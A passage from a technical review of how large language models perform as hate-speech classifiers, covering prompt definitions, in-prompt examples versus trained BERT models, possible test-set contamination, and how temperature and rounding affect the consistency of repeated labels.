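|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft yes/no | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 17% |
| strict yes/no | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 4% |
| description, soft yes/no | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 7% |
| description, strict yes/no | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 2% |

The description and the strict wording each made the model flag fewer posts, and together they cut the number by about half, from roughly 290 to 140, but F1 barely changed. A majority vote over the four prompts did a little better, with an F1 of 0.53, and the same vote with the question about contempt reached 0.54, though the vote needs four requests per post. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher under every wording than the best BERT model trained on more than 5,000 posts from the same collection, which scored 0.43.

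Roy and colleagues got mixed results from definitions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding them raised macro-F1 from 0.39 to 0.49 on HateXplain and from 0.32 to 0.36 on the extremist tweets, but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.63 on the toxic comments, where the model already flagged too many comments and the definitions made it flag more. On HateXplain, the model had often labelled offensive posts as hate speech, but with definitions it often labelled hate speech as merely offensive instead. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, got worse on HateXplain with the same definitions.

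Several later studies use HateCheck, a test suite of 3,728 short English sentences, about 69% of them hateful. Most are built from templates, and each tests one skill, such as recognising a threat or telling a hateful statement from its denial. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) ran three open models on it in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*. Bateni (2026) ran three smaller ones in *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Both studies compared a prompt without a definition of hate speech with one containing the definition HateCheck's creators used for its labels. The table shows macro-F1 for prompts without labelled examples.

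| Model | Study | No definition | HateCheck's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Melis and colleagues | 0.848 | 0.767 |
| Mistral 7B | Melis and colleagues | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Flan-T5 XL | Melis and colleagues | 0.722 | 0.760 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Bateni | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Bateni | 0.802 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Bateni | 0.750 | 0.825 |

The definition matches these labels, yet it helped only the two of the six models that had done worst without it. A definition may be most useful to a model whose concept of hate speech is vague or far from the labels. Llama-3 may be a special case, because Melis and colleagues suspect that its training data included HateCheck. If so, it may have memorized some answers, and a longer prompt could have interfered with their recall. Bateni also tried breaking the definition into criteria such as the target group and the possible consequences,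 but this structured version did no better than plain text.

Another Delft thesis, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026), tested Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with seven definitions of hate speech, some adapted from the rules of Meta and Reddit and one from Croatian criminal law. The choice of definition hardly affected Llama's accuracy, which stayed between 0.84 and 0.86, but the share of harmless sentences Llama flagged ranged from 32% with the Reddit version to 47% with the Croatian one.

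The Croatian text, which is about public incitement to violence or hatred, had opposite effects on the two models. Llama flagged more harmless sentences with it than with any other definition and missed only 2% of the hateful ones. Qwen flagged the fewest harmless sentences with it, 21%, but missed 18% of the hateful ones, compared with 3% with the Reddit text. A narrow legal definition should make a model flag fewer sentences, but it did so only for Qwen. A prompt that works on one model therefore needs testing again on its replacement when the provider retires that model, as OpenAI has done with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

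A definition can also make the answers less consistent. Santos (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions*, a third thesis from the same Delft project, ran Llama-3 8B on HateCheck with no definition, with two articles of Bulgarian law and with Reddit's main rule on hate. For each sentence, Santos drew 50 labels at random from the model's probabilities for "hateful" and "not hateful", without rerunning the model. On average, two draws agreed on 95.8% of sentences without a definition, 95.2% with Reddit's rule and 93.4% with the Bulgarian law. Both drops are statistically significant, but the one for Reddit's rule is tiny. The simulation measures how close the probabilities are to an even split, and the definitions moved more sentences towards that split. Morbidoni and Sarra found a similar effect when they reran GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1. With the strict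 wording, the description lowered kappa between runs from 0.98 to 0.91.

Santos also reports the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's probability and the correct answer, for which lower is better. It rose from 0.104 without a definition to about 0.157 with either text. This increase is less informative about the model because the correct answers followed HateCheck's definition, not the one in the prompt. Article 162 of the Bulgarian code, for example, covers hatred on grounds of race, nationality or ethnic origin. A model that followed this article exactly would not flag an attack on women, which would count as an error on HateCheck.

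### Does the model apply the definition or repeat it?

These results have two possible explanations. The model may be able to identify hate speech well enough but lack the user's policy on what counts, which a definition supplies. The low precision that Bauer and colleagues got on the SemEval tweets with a prompt that never mentioned women or immigrants fits this explanation. Alternatively, the model may sort tweets by its own notion of hate and use the definition mainly to word its justifications.

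Li and colleagues write that ChatGPT applied their definitions accurately, but also that it "parroted" the prompts in its reasoning. The phrase "a targeted group", which comes straight from their definition, occurs 2,388 times in the explanations for "hateful". But a model asked to explain a label is likely to borrow wording from a definition in its prompt, whether or not the definition influenced the label. All five of their prompts contained the definitions, so the experiments can't show how ChatGPT would have labelled the tweets without them.

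The explanations are more informative where they depart from the definition. One comment insulted another user's intelligence, and the model classified it as not hateful because it didn't target a group based on race, ethnicity, religion, gender or another characteristic. Li and colleagues' definition contains no such list. The list must have come from the model's training data, which would have included many policies like those of X and Meta. The addition did no harm here, since the definition already requires a group, but if a user's policy protects an unusual group, the model could apply the standard list unnoticed.

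The best evidence that models do use definitions comes from changing one clause at a time. Melis and colleagues built their definitions from fixed pieces of text, so two versions could differ only in the clause being tested. When they added exceptions to Mistral's prompt, explaining that attacks on a person's character, ideas or opinions do not count as hate speech, its errors on harmless sentences that look hateful fell from 35% without any definition to 23%. A clause on irony, stereotypes and coded language reduced its errors on a group of harder hateful sentences from 19% to 16%. Each clause helped with the cases it described, which repetition alone would not explain. Clauses can also interfere with each other, as adding the exceptions to Mistral's best definition lowered its macro-F1 from 0.817 to 0.786.

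On a set of real social media posts, Melis and colleagues compared their basic definition with the dataset's own, which contained the same elements in different words. Llama-3 scored 0.707 with the first and 0.742 with the second, so a definition's effect depends partly on its phrasing and not only on the policy it expresses. In Dragomir's thesis, Llama misclassified 355 of the 3,728 sentences under all seven definitions, and Qwen misclassified 228. For both models, more than half of these sentences condemned hate speech while mentioning or quoting it, and most people would call them harmless under any of the definitions.

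A definition in the prompt seems to shift the model's existing notion of hate without replacing it. Clauses about particular kinds of post are more dependable than a general statement or a passage of law. It is less clear how far this holds for the strongest current models, because the 2025 and 2026 studies here used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model may follow an unfamiliar policy more closely.

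Tweets on which two policies disagree can show whether a given model applies the definition in its prompt. For example, the statement that all poor people are stupid is HOF under HASOC, but X's rule on hateful conduct does not cover it. If the model flags the tweet when given HASOC's definition but not when given X's, the definition is affecting the label. If the label stays the same and only the explanation changes to match each text, the model is repeating the definition without applying it. A few dozen such tweets, chosen where the user's policy differs from the common ones, would test a prompt better than a thousand tweets on which every policy agrees.

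## Labelled examples in the prompt and for training

A user can test a prompt on a few dozen labelled tweets and copy some of them into the prompt as examples. With thousands, the user can train a classifier. Labels cost money because somebody has to read every tweet, so it helps to know how much a dozen or several thousand of them improve results over an instruction alone.

### How examples in the prompt work

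Bauer and colleagues put their twelve examples after a system message that stated the task and the labels. Each example was a user message with a tweet, followed by an assistant message with its label. The tweet to classify came last. The prompt therefore presented the twelve labels as the model's own earlier answers, although the model had not produced them. Dehghan and Yanikoglu (2024), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Ability to Detect Hate Speech in Turkish Tweets*, instead wrote seven examples into a single block of text, each followed by its label.

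Examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so a program has to send them again with every new tweet. With Bauer and colleagues' prompt, the model processes twelve example tweets to label each new one. The examples work through attention, which makes the model more likely to predict a label that followed similar tweets earlier in the prompt.

In the train example, where only two labels were possible, scores of 4 and 3 gave "Hate" a probability of 0.731. Suppose the prompt also contains an invented tweet that swears about a late bus, labelled "Hate and Offensive". If this raises the score of "Hate" from 4 to 5, its probability rises to 0.881. The example shows that swearing at nobody in particular counts as HOF, which Deroy and Maity's two sentences left out.

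The user has to choose which tweets to include as examples, how many of each label, and in what order. Bauer and colleagues used twelve examples because their datasets had two to four labels, and twelve divides evenly by each of those numbers. They put the tweets in random order. An equal split between the labels is an easy default, but it also suggests to the model how common hate is. Where hateful tweets are rare, a prompt in which half the examples are hateful may lead the model to flag too many tweets. Order can matter because a model may favour the label of the last example. Dehghan and Yanikoglu put three harmless tweets first and then four hateful ones in rising order of severity, so the tweet to be classified always came straight after the worst example.

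### Three examples for GPT-3

The 2021 experiments by Chiu and colleagues used comments from YouTube and Reddit rather than tweets. In most of them, GPT-3 classified each comment as racist or not, or as sexist or not. Half the comments in each test were hateful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a later version, the model chose between "racist", "sexist" and "neither", given one example of each.

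| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy on racism | Accuracy on sexism |
|---|---|---|
| none | 58% | 55% |
| one | 55% | 55% |
| three, for a single category | 64% | 70% |
| three, one for each of the three labels | 83% | 85% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 55% to 67% for prompts with zero or one example, and later papers repeat it. In the results, however, 67% is the average for prompts with three examples, and a single example did not help.

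The jump in the last row is partly due to the mix of comments in the test. For those figures, Chiu and colleagues counted 60 hateful comments of the relevant kind and 120 harmless ones, so a model that always answered "neither" would be right two thirds of the time. But F1 also rose, from 0.67 to 0.79 on racism and from 0.68 to 0.77 on sexism. A high F1 should be harder to reach when a smaller share of the comments is hateful, so the gain looks real, but smaller than the accuracy figures suggest.

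Chiu and colleagues repeated the three-label test with ten different sets of examples. Accuracy on racism ranged from 72% to 91% depending on the set, although every set had the same make-up. When they added a sentence telling the model to choose one of the three labels, the set that had scored 91% fell to 72%, the lowest of the ten. A user who tries several sets and keeps the best one therefore has to repeat the search after changing the instruction. The added sentence also cut recall on sexism from 79% to 50%, though it raised the overall share of comments labelled correctly from 65% to 71%.

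*Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) tested models on hateful Twitter posts in English, Italian, Portuguese, Polish and Spanish, using prompts with either no examples or four. It found that the models made little effective use of the examples.

### Twelve examples for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could follow a plain instruction, so they relied less on examples to understand the task. Bauer and colleagues tested both on the SemEval tweets about women and immigrants, and on 860 tweets from another SemEval contest, 28% of which were labelled offensive. The table compares their macro-F1 with that of the best trained model on the public leaderboard.

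| Task | Model | No examples | Twelve examples | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | GPT-3.5 | 0.426 | 0.699 | 0.564 |
| Hate | GPT-4 | 0.649 | 0.628 | 0.564 |
| Offence | GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.674 | 0.822 |
| Offence | GPT-4 | 0.770 | 0.699 | 0.822 |

Of the four scores, only precision improved, from 0.45 to over 0.60. Bauer and colleagues think this is because the examples showed that only attacks on women and immigrants counted.

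A test in their appendix supports this. When the instruction named the two target groups and gave no examples, GPT-3.5 scored 0.720, slightly better than with twelve example tweets. Adding the twelve tweets to that instruction lowered the score to 0.708. Naming the groups was therefore enough to replace the examples, as one might expect from the studies of definitions.

The examples complicate this explanation. None of the six harmless ones attacks a group other than women or immigrants, so no example shows that such attacks don't count as hateful. The list does show that some rude tweets are not hateful, such as one that calls another user hysterical. GPT-3.5 may just have become more reluctant to flag tweets. Without guidance, it seems to have used "hateful" to mean much the same as "offensive". When Bauer and colleagues asked it to find offensive tweets in the hate dataset, macro-F1 was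 0.399, close to the 0.426 for hateful ones. Either naming the target groups or showing it a few rude but harmless tweets could have narrowed that reading.

The model's interpretation of "offensive" was already close to the labels, and adding examples made its results worse. Bauer and colleagues suspect that their randomly chosen examples were "more confusing than helpful", and the list would probably mislead a person too. One tweet that calls the Antifa movement sick and demented is labelled "not offensive", while another that only says something looked like Antifa training is labelled "offensive". The printed list also has seven offensive tweets and five harmless ones, instead of the planned six of each.

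On offence, the examples lowered GPT-4's score by 0.071 and GPT-3.5's by 0.052. On another task, sorting tweets by emotion, twelve examples raised GPT-4's score from 0.672 to 0.805 and GPT-3.5's by only 0.01. Bauer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is more sensitive to examples, good or bad. They may be right, but they drew only one set of twelve for each task, and Chiu and colleagues' ten sets show how much scores can depend on which examples are drawn.

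### Whether GPT-4 had seen the test tweets

GPT-4's score of 0.649 on hate without examples surprised Bauer and colleagues, because the prompt gave no indication of the dataset's narrow definition. They took the score as evidence of test-set contamination, meaning that the model's training data had included the test tweets. They could not check this because OpenAI does not publish its training data.

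Contamination is a risk with public datasets. The SemEval tweets had been online for years when GPT-4 came out. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) examined OLMo, a family of models whose training data are public, and found that the data contained between a third and three fifths of the test texts from three well-known hate datasets, including SemEval. But *From Specialization to Generalization* points out that seeing a text is different from seeing it with its label. Most of these texts come from social media, which models are trained on in bulk, and a tweet without its label reveals little about how an annotator would judge it.

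The evidence that GPT-4 memorised the labels is weak. A model that had memorised them should have scored far above 0.649, and GPT-3.5 scored higher than that once the instruction named the targets. GPT-4 may use "hateful" more narrowly than GPT-3.5 does, which would bring its answers closer to the dataset's labels even if it hadn't memorised them. GPT-5-mini, a newer model, scored 0.668 on the same task in *From Specialization to Generalization*. A model can also do well on a dataset it hasn't seen. Shubeli and colleagues removed every text that matched OLMo's training data from another dataset, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo still ranked hateful texts above harmless ones 87% of the time.

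The suspicion still matters for anyone choosing a model from published scores. A safer test than any public dataset is a few hundred recent tweets that the user has labelled and never posted with their labels.

### Thousands of labels

Dehghan and Yanikoglu compared all three amounts of labelled data on Turkish tweets about immigrants and refugees. They prompted text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that they call ChatGPT, with either no examples or seven, and they trained BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT, on 5,924 labelled tweets. The test set had 361 hateful tweets and 1,119 harmless ones.

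| Method | Hateful tweets found | Harmless tweets flagged | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no examples | 121 | 192 | 70.81% | 0.585 |
| Prompt, seven examples | 209 | 354 | 65.81% | 0.602 |
| Trained BERTurk | 208 | 110 | 82.22% | 0.749 |

With examples, accuracy fell but macro-F1 rose, because the model flagged nearly twice as many tweets as hateful and about the same share of them, a little under 40%, were hateful. Dehghan and Yanikoglu write that the examples helped the model avoid false positives, but their counts include 162 more false positives with examples than without. The examples were mostly hateful, with the worst one last, which could well have led the model to flag more tweets. One of the "not hateful" examples calls for the deportation of every refugee, although the dataset's definition of hate includes calls for exclusion.

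The trained model found as many hateful tweets as the prompt with seven examples and raised less than a third as many false alarms. Labelling every tweet harmless would have given an accuracy of 75.6%, higher than that of either prompt. The result is clear for this model and language, but text-davinci-003 was already old in 2024, and Turkish is probably harder for it than English.

GPT-4o, a newer model, did better on German. In *Digital Guardians*, Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1,592 reader comments from online newspapers, 329 of them hateful, and included the newspapers' definition of hate speech in every prompt. Its F1 for the hateful class was 0.592 with no examples, 0.581 with one and 0.587 with four. A German BERT model trained on comments from the same collection scored 0.472. Its developers had tuned it to miss as few hateful comments as possible, so it found 85%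 of them but also flagged 577 harmless ones. Weber and colleagues prefer a combined score that gives extra weight to recall, and on that measure GPT-4o's lead shrinks to about 0.05.

Here prompting did better even though the training data came from the same source as the test. Wrong labels may explain this. Weber and colleagues suspected errors in the test set, so three annotators rechecked the comments where GPT-4o disagreed with the label, without knowing its answer. They changed 201 labels, all to GPT-4o's answer, and its lead on the combined score grew to about 0.10. As Weber and colleagues acknowledge, this procedure favours GPT-4o, because nobody rechecked any wrong labels it agreed with. The second round of results is also hard to interpret because GPT-4o, given four examples, flagged about 450 comments in the original test and about 650 in the repeat, and correcting the test labels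 cannot change how many comments a model flags.

A trained model again scored highest on Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in Latin letters. Zubair's master's thesis, *Hate Speech Classification in Roman Urdu* (2025), used 72,771 comments, 18% of them toxic. GPT-3.5 had a macro-F1 of 0.67 with no examples in the prompt and 0.86 with ten, five for each label. Zubair also trained several models on about 43,700 of the comments. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 0.94, while a multilingual BERT reached 0.82, lower than GPT-3.5 with ten examples.

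The F1 of 0.86 is somewhat inflated. Zubair processed the comments in batches of 100 and took the ten examples from the batch that GPT-3.5 was about to label, so the prompt contained the right answers for ten comments in each batch. Getting those ten right would raise accuracy only from 72% to about 75%. Accuracy rose to 91%, so most of the gain must have come from something else. The overlap matters more for F1, because the ten examples included five of the roughly 18 toxic comments in a typical batch.

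*From Specialization to Generalization* has the broadest comparison, pooling 36 English collections, about 650,000 items in all, to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Across 17 tasks the trained model averaged 0.703, against 0.504 for the same model prompted without examples and 0.553 for GPT-5-mini. None of the few-shot prompts the researchers tried matched the prompt without examples. The average includes harder tasks such as naming the target of an insult. The table shows macro-F1 on the five tasks that involve only deciding whether a post is hateful, sexist or offensive. For the column "trained on the others", the researchers left out the training data of the collection being tested.

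| Collection | Qwen, prompted | GPT-5-mini, prompted | Qwen, trained on the others | Qwen, trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny on Twitter (2018) | 0.598 | 0.709 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Sexism on Reddit and Gab (2023) | 0.667 | 0.730 | 0.760 | 0.837 |
| HASOC 2019 | 0.715 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.767 |
| SemEval-2019 hate | 0.581 | 0.668 | 0.525 | 0.568 |
| Offensive tweets (2020) | 0.808 | 0.897 | 0.888 | 0.928 |

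Full training did better on four of the five. Much of its advantage depended on labels from the collection being tested. Without those labels, its average score over all 17 tasks fell from 0.703 to 0.564. On HASOC 2019, training on all the other collections did slightly worse than no training. The prompts contained no definitions, and the researchers call them unoptimised, so a careful user could probably narrow the gap with better prompts. GPT-5-mini was a small model for its time, and stronger ones have come out since.

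### When the data have shifted

The SemEval hate tweets are the exception in that table, as they were for Bauer and colleagues, because prompting beat a model trained on the contest's own tweets, some of which were outdated.

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that trained models generally lose much of their accuracy on posts from other collections, though they usually do best on held-out posts from their own. They tend to rely on keywords that happened to appear in posts labelled hateful. For example, a classifier trained on tweets about one election may treat a politician's name as a sign of hate.

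Shubeli and colleagues measured the loss by training BERT on one of three English collections and testing it on another, for all six combinations. They used AUC, the chance that a model scores a random hateful post above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. BERT averaged 0.672. An 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, prompted with ten different wordings and two fixed examples from outside the three collections, averaged 0.874. One of the collections is easier than it sounds, because about 70% of its "hate" is tweets that most annotators had called merely offensive, and its harmless class excludes offensive tweets. But Llama-3 also scored well above BERT on the other two.

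They then tested how many new labels BERT would need to catch up. For each combination, they trained it further on randomly chosen posts from the new collection, labelled by humans. In another version, they also trained it on posts that Llama-3 had labelled with high confidence, which requires no annotators.

| Human labels from the new collection | BERT, human labels only | BERT, human and Llama-3 labels |
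|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 |

Trained on human labels alone, BERT needed between 1,000 and 2,000 of them to pass Llama-3's average of 0.874. With Llama-3's labels added, 200 human labels were enough to nearly match that average. The developer needs the large model only once, to label the training posts, and can then run a small classifier on every tweet with little compute.

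The human labels were useful partly because Llama-3 made many mistakes even when it was confident. On HateXplain, 35% of its confident labels were wrong, nearly all of them on harmless posts that it had called hateful. Choosing posts on which BERT and Llama-3 disagreed found more of these errors than choosing at random (40% against 26%). Yet the average AUC was about the same however the researchers chose the posts, which suggests that a developer with a small budget can take a random sample.

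Labels can also train a model much smaller than BERT. Girón and colleagues have a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each post, such as whether it targets a protected group, whether it contains a slur and whether the author is only quoting someone. The language model isn't asked whether the post is hateful. A decision tree, a short series of if-then rules, learns from labelled posts which combinations of answers count as hate in that dataset. This method did worse than full training on posts from the same collection, though the gap was smaller with larger language models. Its scores dropped less on other collections. It needs ten requests per post.

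This doesn't work if the new labels come from tweets too different from the ones being classified. Shubeli and colleagues also tested their method on the official SemEval test set, using 2,000 human labels from the contest's older training data. BERT scored 0.657 or 0.683, depending on the collection it had started from, while Llama-3 scored 0.763 with no labels from the contest. With the same number of labels, BERT had beaten Llama-3 by about 0.07 on tweets held out from that training data.

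## Temperature and repeated runs

The software that runs the model draws tokens at random, so the same prompt can return HOF for a tweet on one request and NOT on the next. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Most of the results so far do not account for this variation.

### What temperature does to the two labels

Temperature, written T, divides every score before the softmax step:

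P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T divides each token's score before the softmax, so T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax formula. A lower temperature widens the gaps between scores and makes the highest-scoring token more likely, while a higher one narrows them. Since dividing by zero is impossible, at T = 0 the software takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling.

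For the invented tweet about the cancelled train, the scores were 4 for "Hate", 3 for "Non" and 1 for "The". The probabilities change with temperature as follows.

| Temperature | Hate | Non | The |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.798 | 0.191 | 0.011 |
| 0.9 | 0.733 | 0.241 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.332 | 0.122 |

At T = 2, about one reply in eight would start with "The" and probably not contain a usable label. A high temperature therefore loses some answers as well as mixing up the two labels.

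If only the two labels matter, the formula becomes simpler. Let d be the gap between their scores. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential of the lower score leaves

P(less likely label) = 1 / (1 + exp(d / T))

| Gap between the scores | T = 0.25 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.9 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31% | 43% | 44% | 45% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 19% | 25% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 5.4% | 9.8% | 12% |
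| 4 | practically 0 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

Temperature mainly affects borderline tweets, where the model slightly prefers one label. When the logit gap between two labels is 0.2, the choice is close to 50/50 at any of the higher temperatures, but when the gap is 4, the label hardly ever changes.

Temperature doesn't change which label the model scores highest. The HASOC prompt never mentions profanity, so the model might well score "Non" four points above "Hate" for a tweet that merely swears. It would then get that tweet wrong every time at T = 0 and about 99 times in 100 at T = 0.9. Only a better prompt, better examples or a better model can correct such an error.

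Even rare draws of the less likely label add up over many tweets. If a platform runs 100,000 harmless tweets through the model at T = 0.9, and each has a gap of 4 in favour of "Non", the model will label about 1,160 of them "Hate" by chance, compared with practically none at T = 0.

The flip rate is how often a repeated query for the same tweet returns a different label. If the less likely label has probability p, two requests differ with probability 2p(1 − p), because either request may be the one that returns the less likely label. For a gap of 1, this probability is 31% at T = 0.7 and 37% at T = 0.9.

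### Three runs of the HASOC entry

Deroy and Maity ran their two-sentence prompt at temperatures of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Macro-F1 was 0.756 in run 1, 0.751 in run 2 and 0.754 in run 3. They do not say which run used which temperature, though the order suggests that run 1 was at 0.7. They take the small differences as evidence that the model is robust and reliable.

One run at each setting is not enough to separate the effect of temperature from chance. A difference of 0.005 in macro-F1 corresponds to about four tweets out of 888, and a second run at the same temperature could easily have moved the score that far. The temperatures were also close together. For a tweet with a logit gap of 1 between the two labels, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 0.9 only increases the chance of the less likely label from 19% to 25%.

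Two runs with similar accuracy can label many tweets differently. A run with 75% accuracy gets 222 of the 888 tweets wrong. Two such runs could make the same 222 mistakes and agree on every tweet, or make entirely different mistakes and disagree on 444 tweets, half the test set.

The true figure is probably much nearer the low end, because every run uses the same model scores. As a rough guide, GPT-3.5 Turbo's repeated answers at T = 1 had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.9 in another experiment on abusive comments. If half the HASOC tweets were HOF, that alpha would mean two runs differed on about 5% of tweets, or 44. Each difference is as likely to fix a mistake as to create one, so most cancel out. The 44 changed labels would typically change the number of correctly labelled tweets by about seven, or accuracy by 0.008. The three HASOC scores are therefore compatible with dozens of changed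 labels. Comparing the three sets of labels tweet by tweet would have shown how many changed, but Deroy and Maity do not report doing this.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, did make that kind of comparison, on multiple-choice questions with four options. They asked a model each question ten times at each of three temperatures, and counted an answer as consistent if the model gave it at least nine times out of ten.

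| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Questions answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 0.645 | 79% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 0.616 | 50% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.3 | 0.805 | 98% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.805 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.3 | 0.826 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.0 | 0.823 | 87% |

At a temperature of 1, the small Llama model's accuracy hardly changed across the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.003, but the model answered only half of the questions consistently. The accuracy figures alone would not have revealed this instability. Models with about 70 billion parameters were far more consistent, which suggests that instability is less of a problem with larger models. However, these questions had four options, which leave more room for answers to change than two labels do.

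### Tests that varied the temperature

The figure of 0.9 comes from Li and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 Turbo label their 3,481 comments more than once with the same prompt but do not report how many times. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between the repeats.

| Requested answer | Temperature | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 0 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| number from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
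| number from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The last two rows use the same prompt at different temperatures. Raising T from 0 to 1 lowered alpha by 0.03 to 0.05. Li and colleagues also conclude that yes-or-no answers are probably more stable than numeric ones. This is plausible, but they do not explain whether they computed alpha on the numbers or on labels derived from them, so the first row may not be comparable with the others. They did not try the yes-or-no prompt at T = 1, which is the case that matters most for a classifier.

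The strict yes-or-no prompt flagged about 300 comments as hateful. At that rate, an alpha of 0.97 means that two runs would differ on about 16 comments, which is under half a percent of all the comments but about one for every 19 that the model flagged.

Reiss (2023), in *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, found less agreement on a harder kind of text. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the text of 234 German web pages into news and not news. Reiss wrote ten versions of the instruction and ran each one on every text ten times at T = 0.25 and ten times at T = 1, for a total of 46,800 requests. Alpha for repeated answers was above 0.9 at the lower temperature. At T = 1, alpha for single answers fell below 0.8, the level researchers often require for reliable labels. Alpha between single answers at the two temperatures was 0.75.

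The web pages were full of menus and other clutter, and Reiss expects that shorter, cleaner English texts might produce more consistent answers. Tweets are short, so Li and colleagues' results are probably the better guide here.

Reiss also measured the effect of wording, which was larger. Two instructions differed only in whether they used "classify" and "classification" or "rate" and "rating", yet their answers agreed with an alpha of no more than 0.6, even after pooling repeated answers. Across all 45 pairs of instructions, the average alpha for single answers was 0.43. A user who sets the temperature to 0 but rewords the prompt between two batches of tweets therefore keeps the larger source of variation. Reiss did not compare the answers with human labels, so the study cannot show which temperature or wording was more accurate.

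González-Bustamante (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs in Political Content Text-Annotation*, repeated the test on 1,000 Spanish-language tweets about protests in Argentina and Chile, which human coders had labelled toxic or not. The best-performing models labelled the tweets at the minimum temperature, at 0.25 and at 1. OpenAI's models gave fairly similar labels at all three settings, except for GPT-4, whose labels varied so much that González-Bustamante advises against using it for this task. GPT-3.5 Turbo was probably not tested this way, because it ranked near the bottom of the main comparison. All the requests used the same random seed, which makes the software repeat its random draws as far as it can, so the labels would probably have varied more in ordinary use.

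Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Personified*, tested a wider range of temperatures. They had Flan-T5-XXL, Google's open 11-billion-parameter model, label about 11,000 posts from HateXplain 100 times each, at temperatures drawn at random between 0 and 2. On average the model labelled 56% of the posts hateful, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. Human annotators labelled 43% hateful. The model flagged too many posts, and changing the temperature had almost no effect on this.

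Changing the prompt's content had a much larger effect. When Masud and colleagues added an invented statement that 0% of annotators had called the post hateful, the average share of posts labelled hateful fell to 44.5%. When the invented figure was 100%, it rose to 81%. They report only this share for each run, not how often a given post changed label, so many labels may have changed between runs and cancelled out despite the small standard deviation.

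Tests of newer models give similar results. Tichý and colleagues ran three models from 2026 at six temperatures from 0 to 2 and measured agreement between repeated runs with Cohen's kappa. The models sorted 115 uses of the word "like" in conversation by function. This task is unrelated to hate, but as in hate detection, the models had to choose a label from a short list.

- Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave identical answers in every run at 0 and 0.5. Kappa fell to 0.88 at a temperature of 2, and accuracy dropped a little.
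- GLM-5.1 stayed between 0.89 and 0.92 up to a temperature of 1, with an accuracy of 86% to 88%. At 1.5 kappa fell to 0.74, and 28 of 345 replies were unusable.
- DeepSeek-V4 Pro, in its reasoning mode, stayed at about 0.77 to 0.80 up to a temperature of 1. Its accuracy rose slightly over that range. At 1.5 both of its runs failed completely.

Higher temperatures generally made the answers less repeatable, but accuracy did not fall steadily, and DeepSeek was most accurate at a temperature above 0. That small improvement could be due to chance, because with 115 items one changed answer moves accuracy by almost a percentage point. Temperatures above about 1 seem unsuitable for classification, since 1 was the highest at which all three models still worked normally.

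### Why answers vary at a temperature of zero

At T = 0, the same prompt often returns the same label, but not always, even though there is no random draw. Li and colleagues got an alpha of 0.97 or 0.98 at this setting, slightly short of perfect. OpenAI's Moderation API, a ready-made service that scores text for harmful content, has no temperature setting, yet Weber and colleagues saw slight changes when they sent it the same comments again.

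The likely cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every step, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real models keep more digits, but they also do billions of additions for each token.

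Providers process requests from many users in batches to save money. Batch size can change how the hardware splits up the work, and therefore the order in which it adds numbers. A tweet's scores may then depend slightly on how many other requests arrived at the same time. The difference is usually too small to matter, and changes the label only if the two scores are almost equal.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much variation remains at T = 0. For each of 29 questions, two OpenAI models each judged which of two answers was better, 50 times at T = 1 and ten times at T = 0. Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of a model's verdicts on a question that differ from its most common verdict. At a flip rate of 10%, two requests would get different verdicts 18% of the time.

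| Model | Flip rate at T = 1 | Flip rate at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
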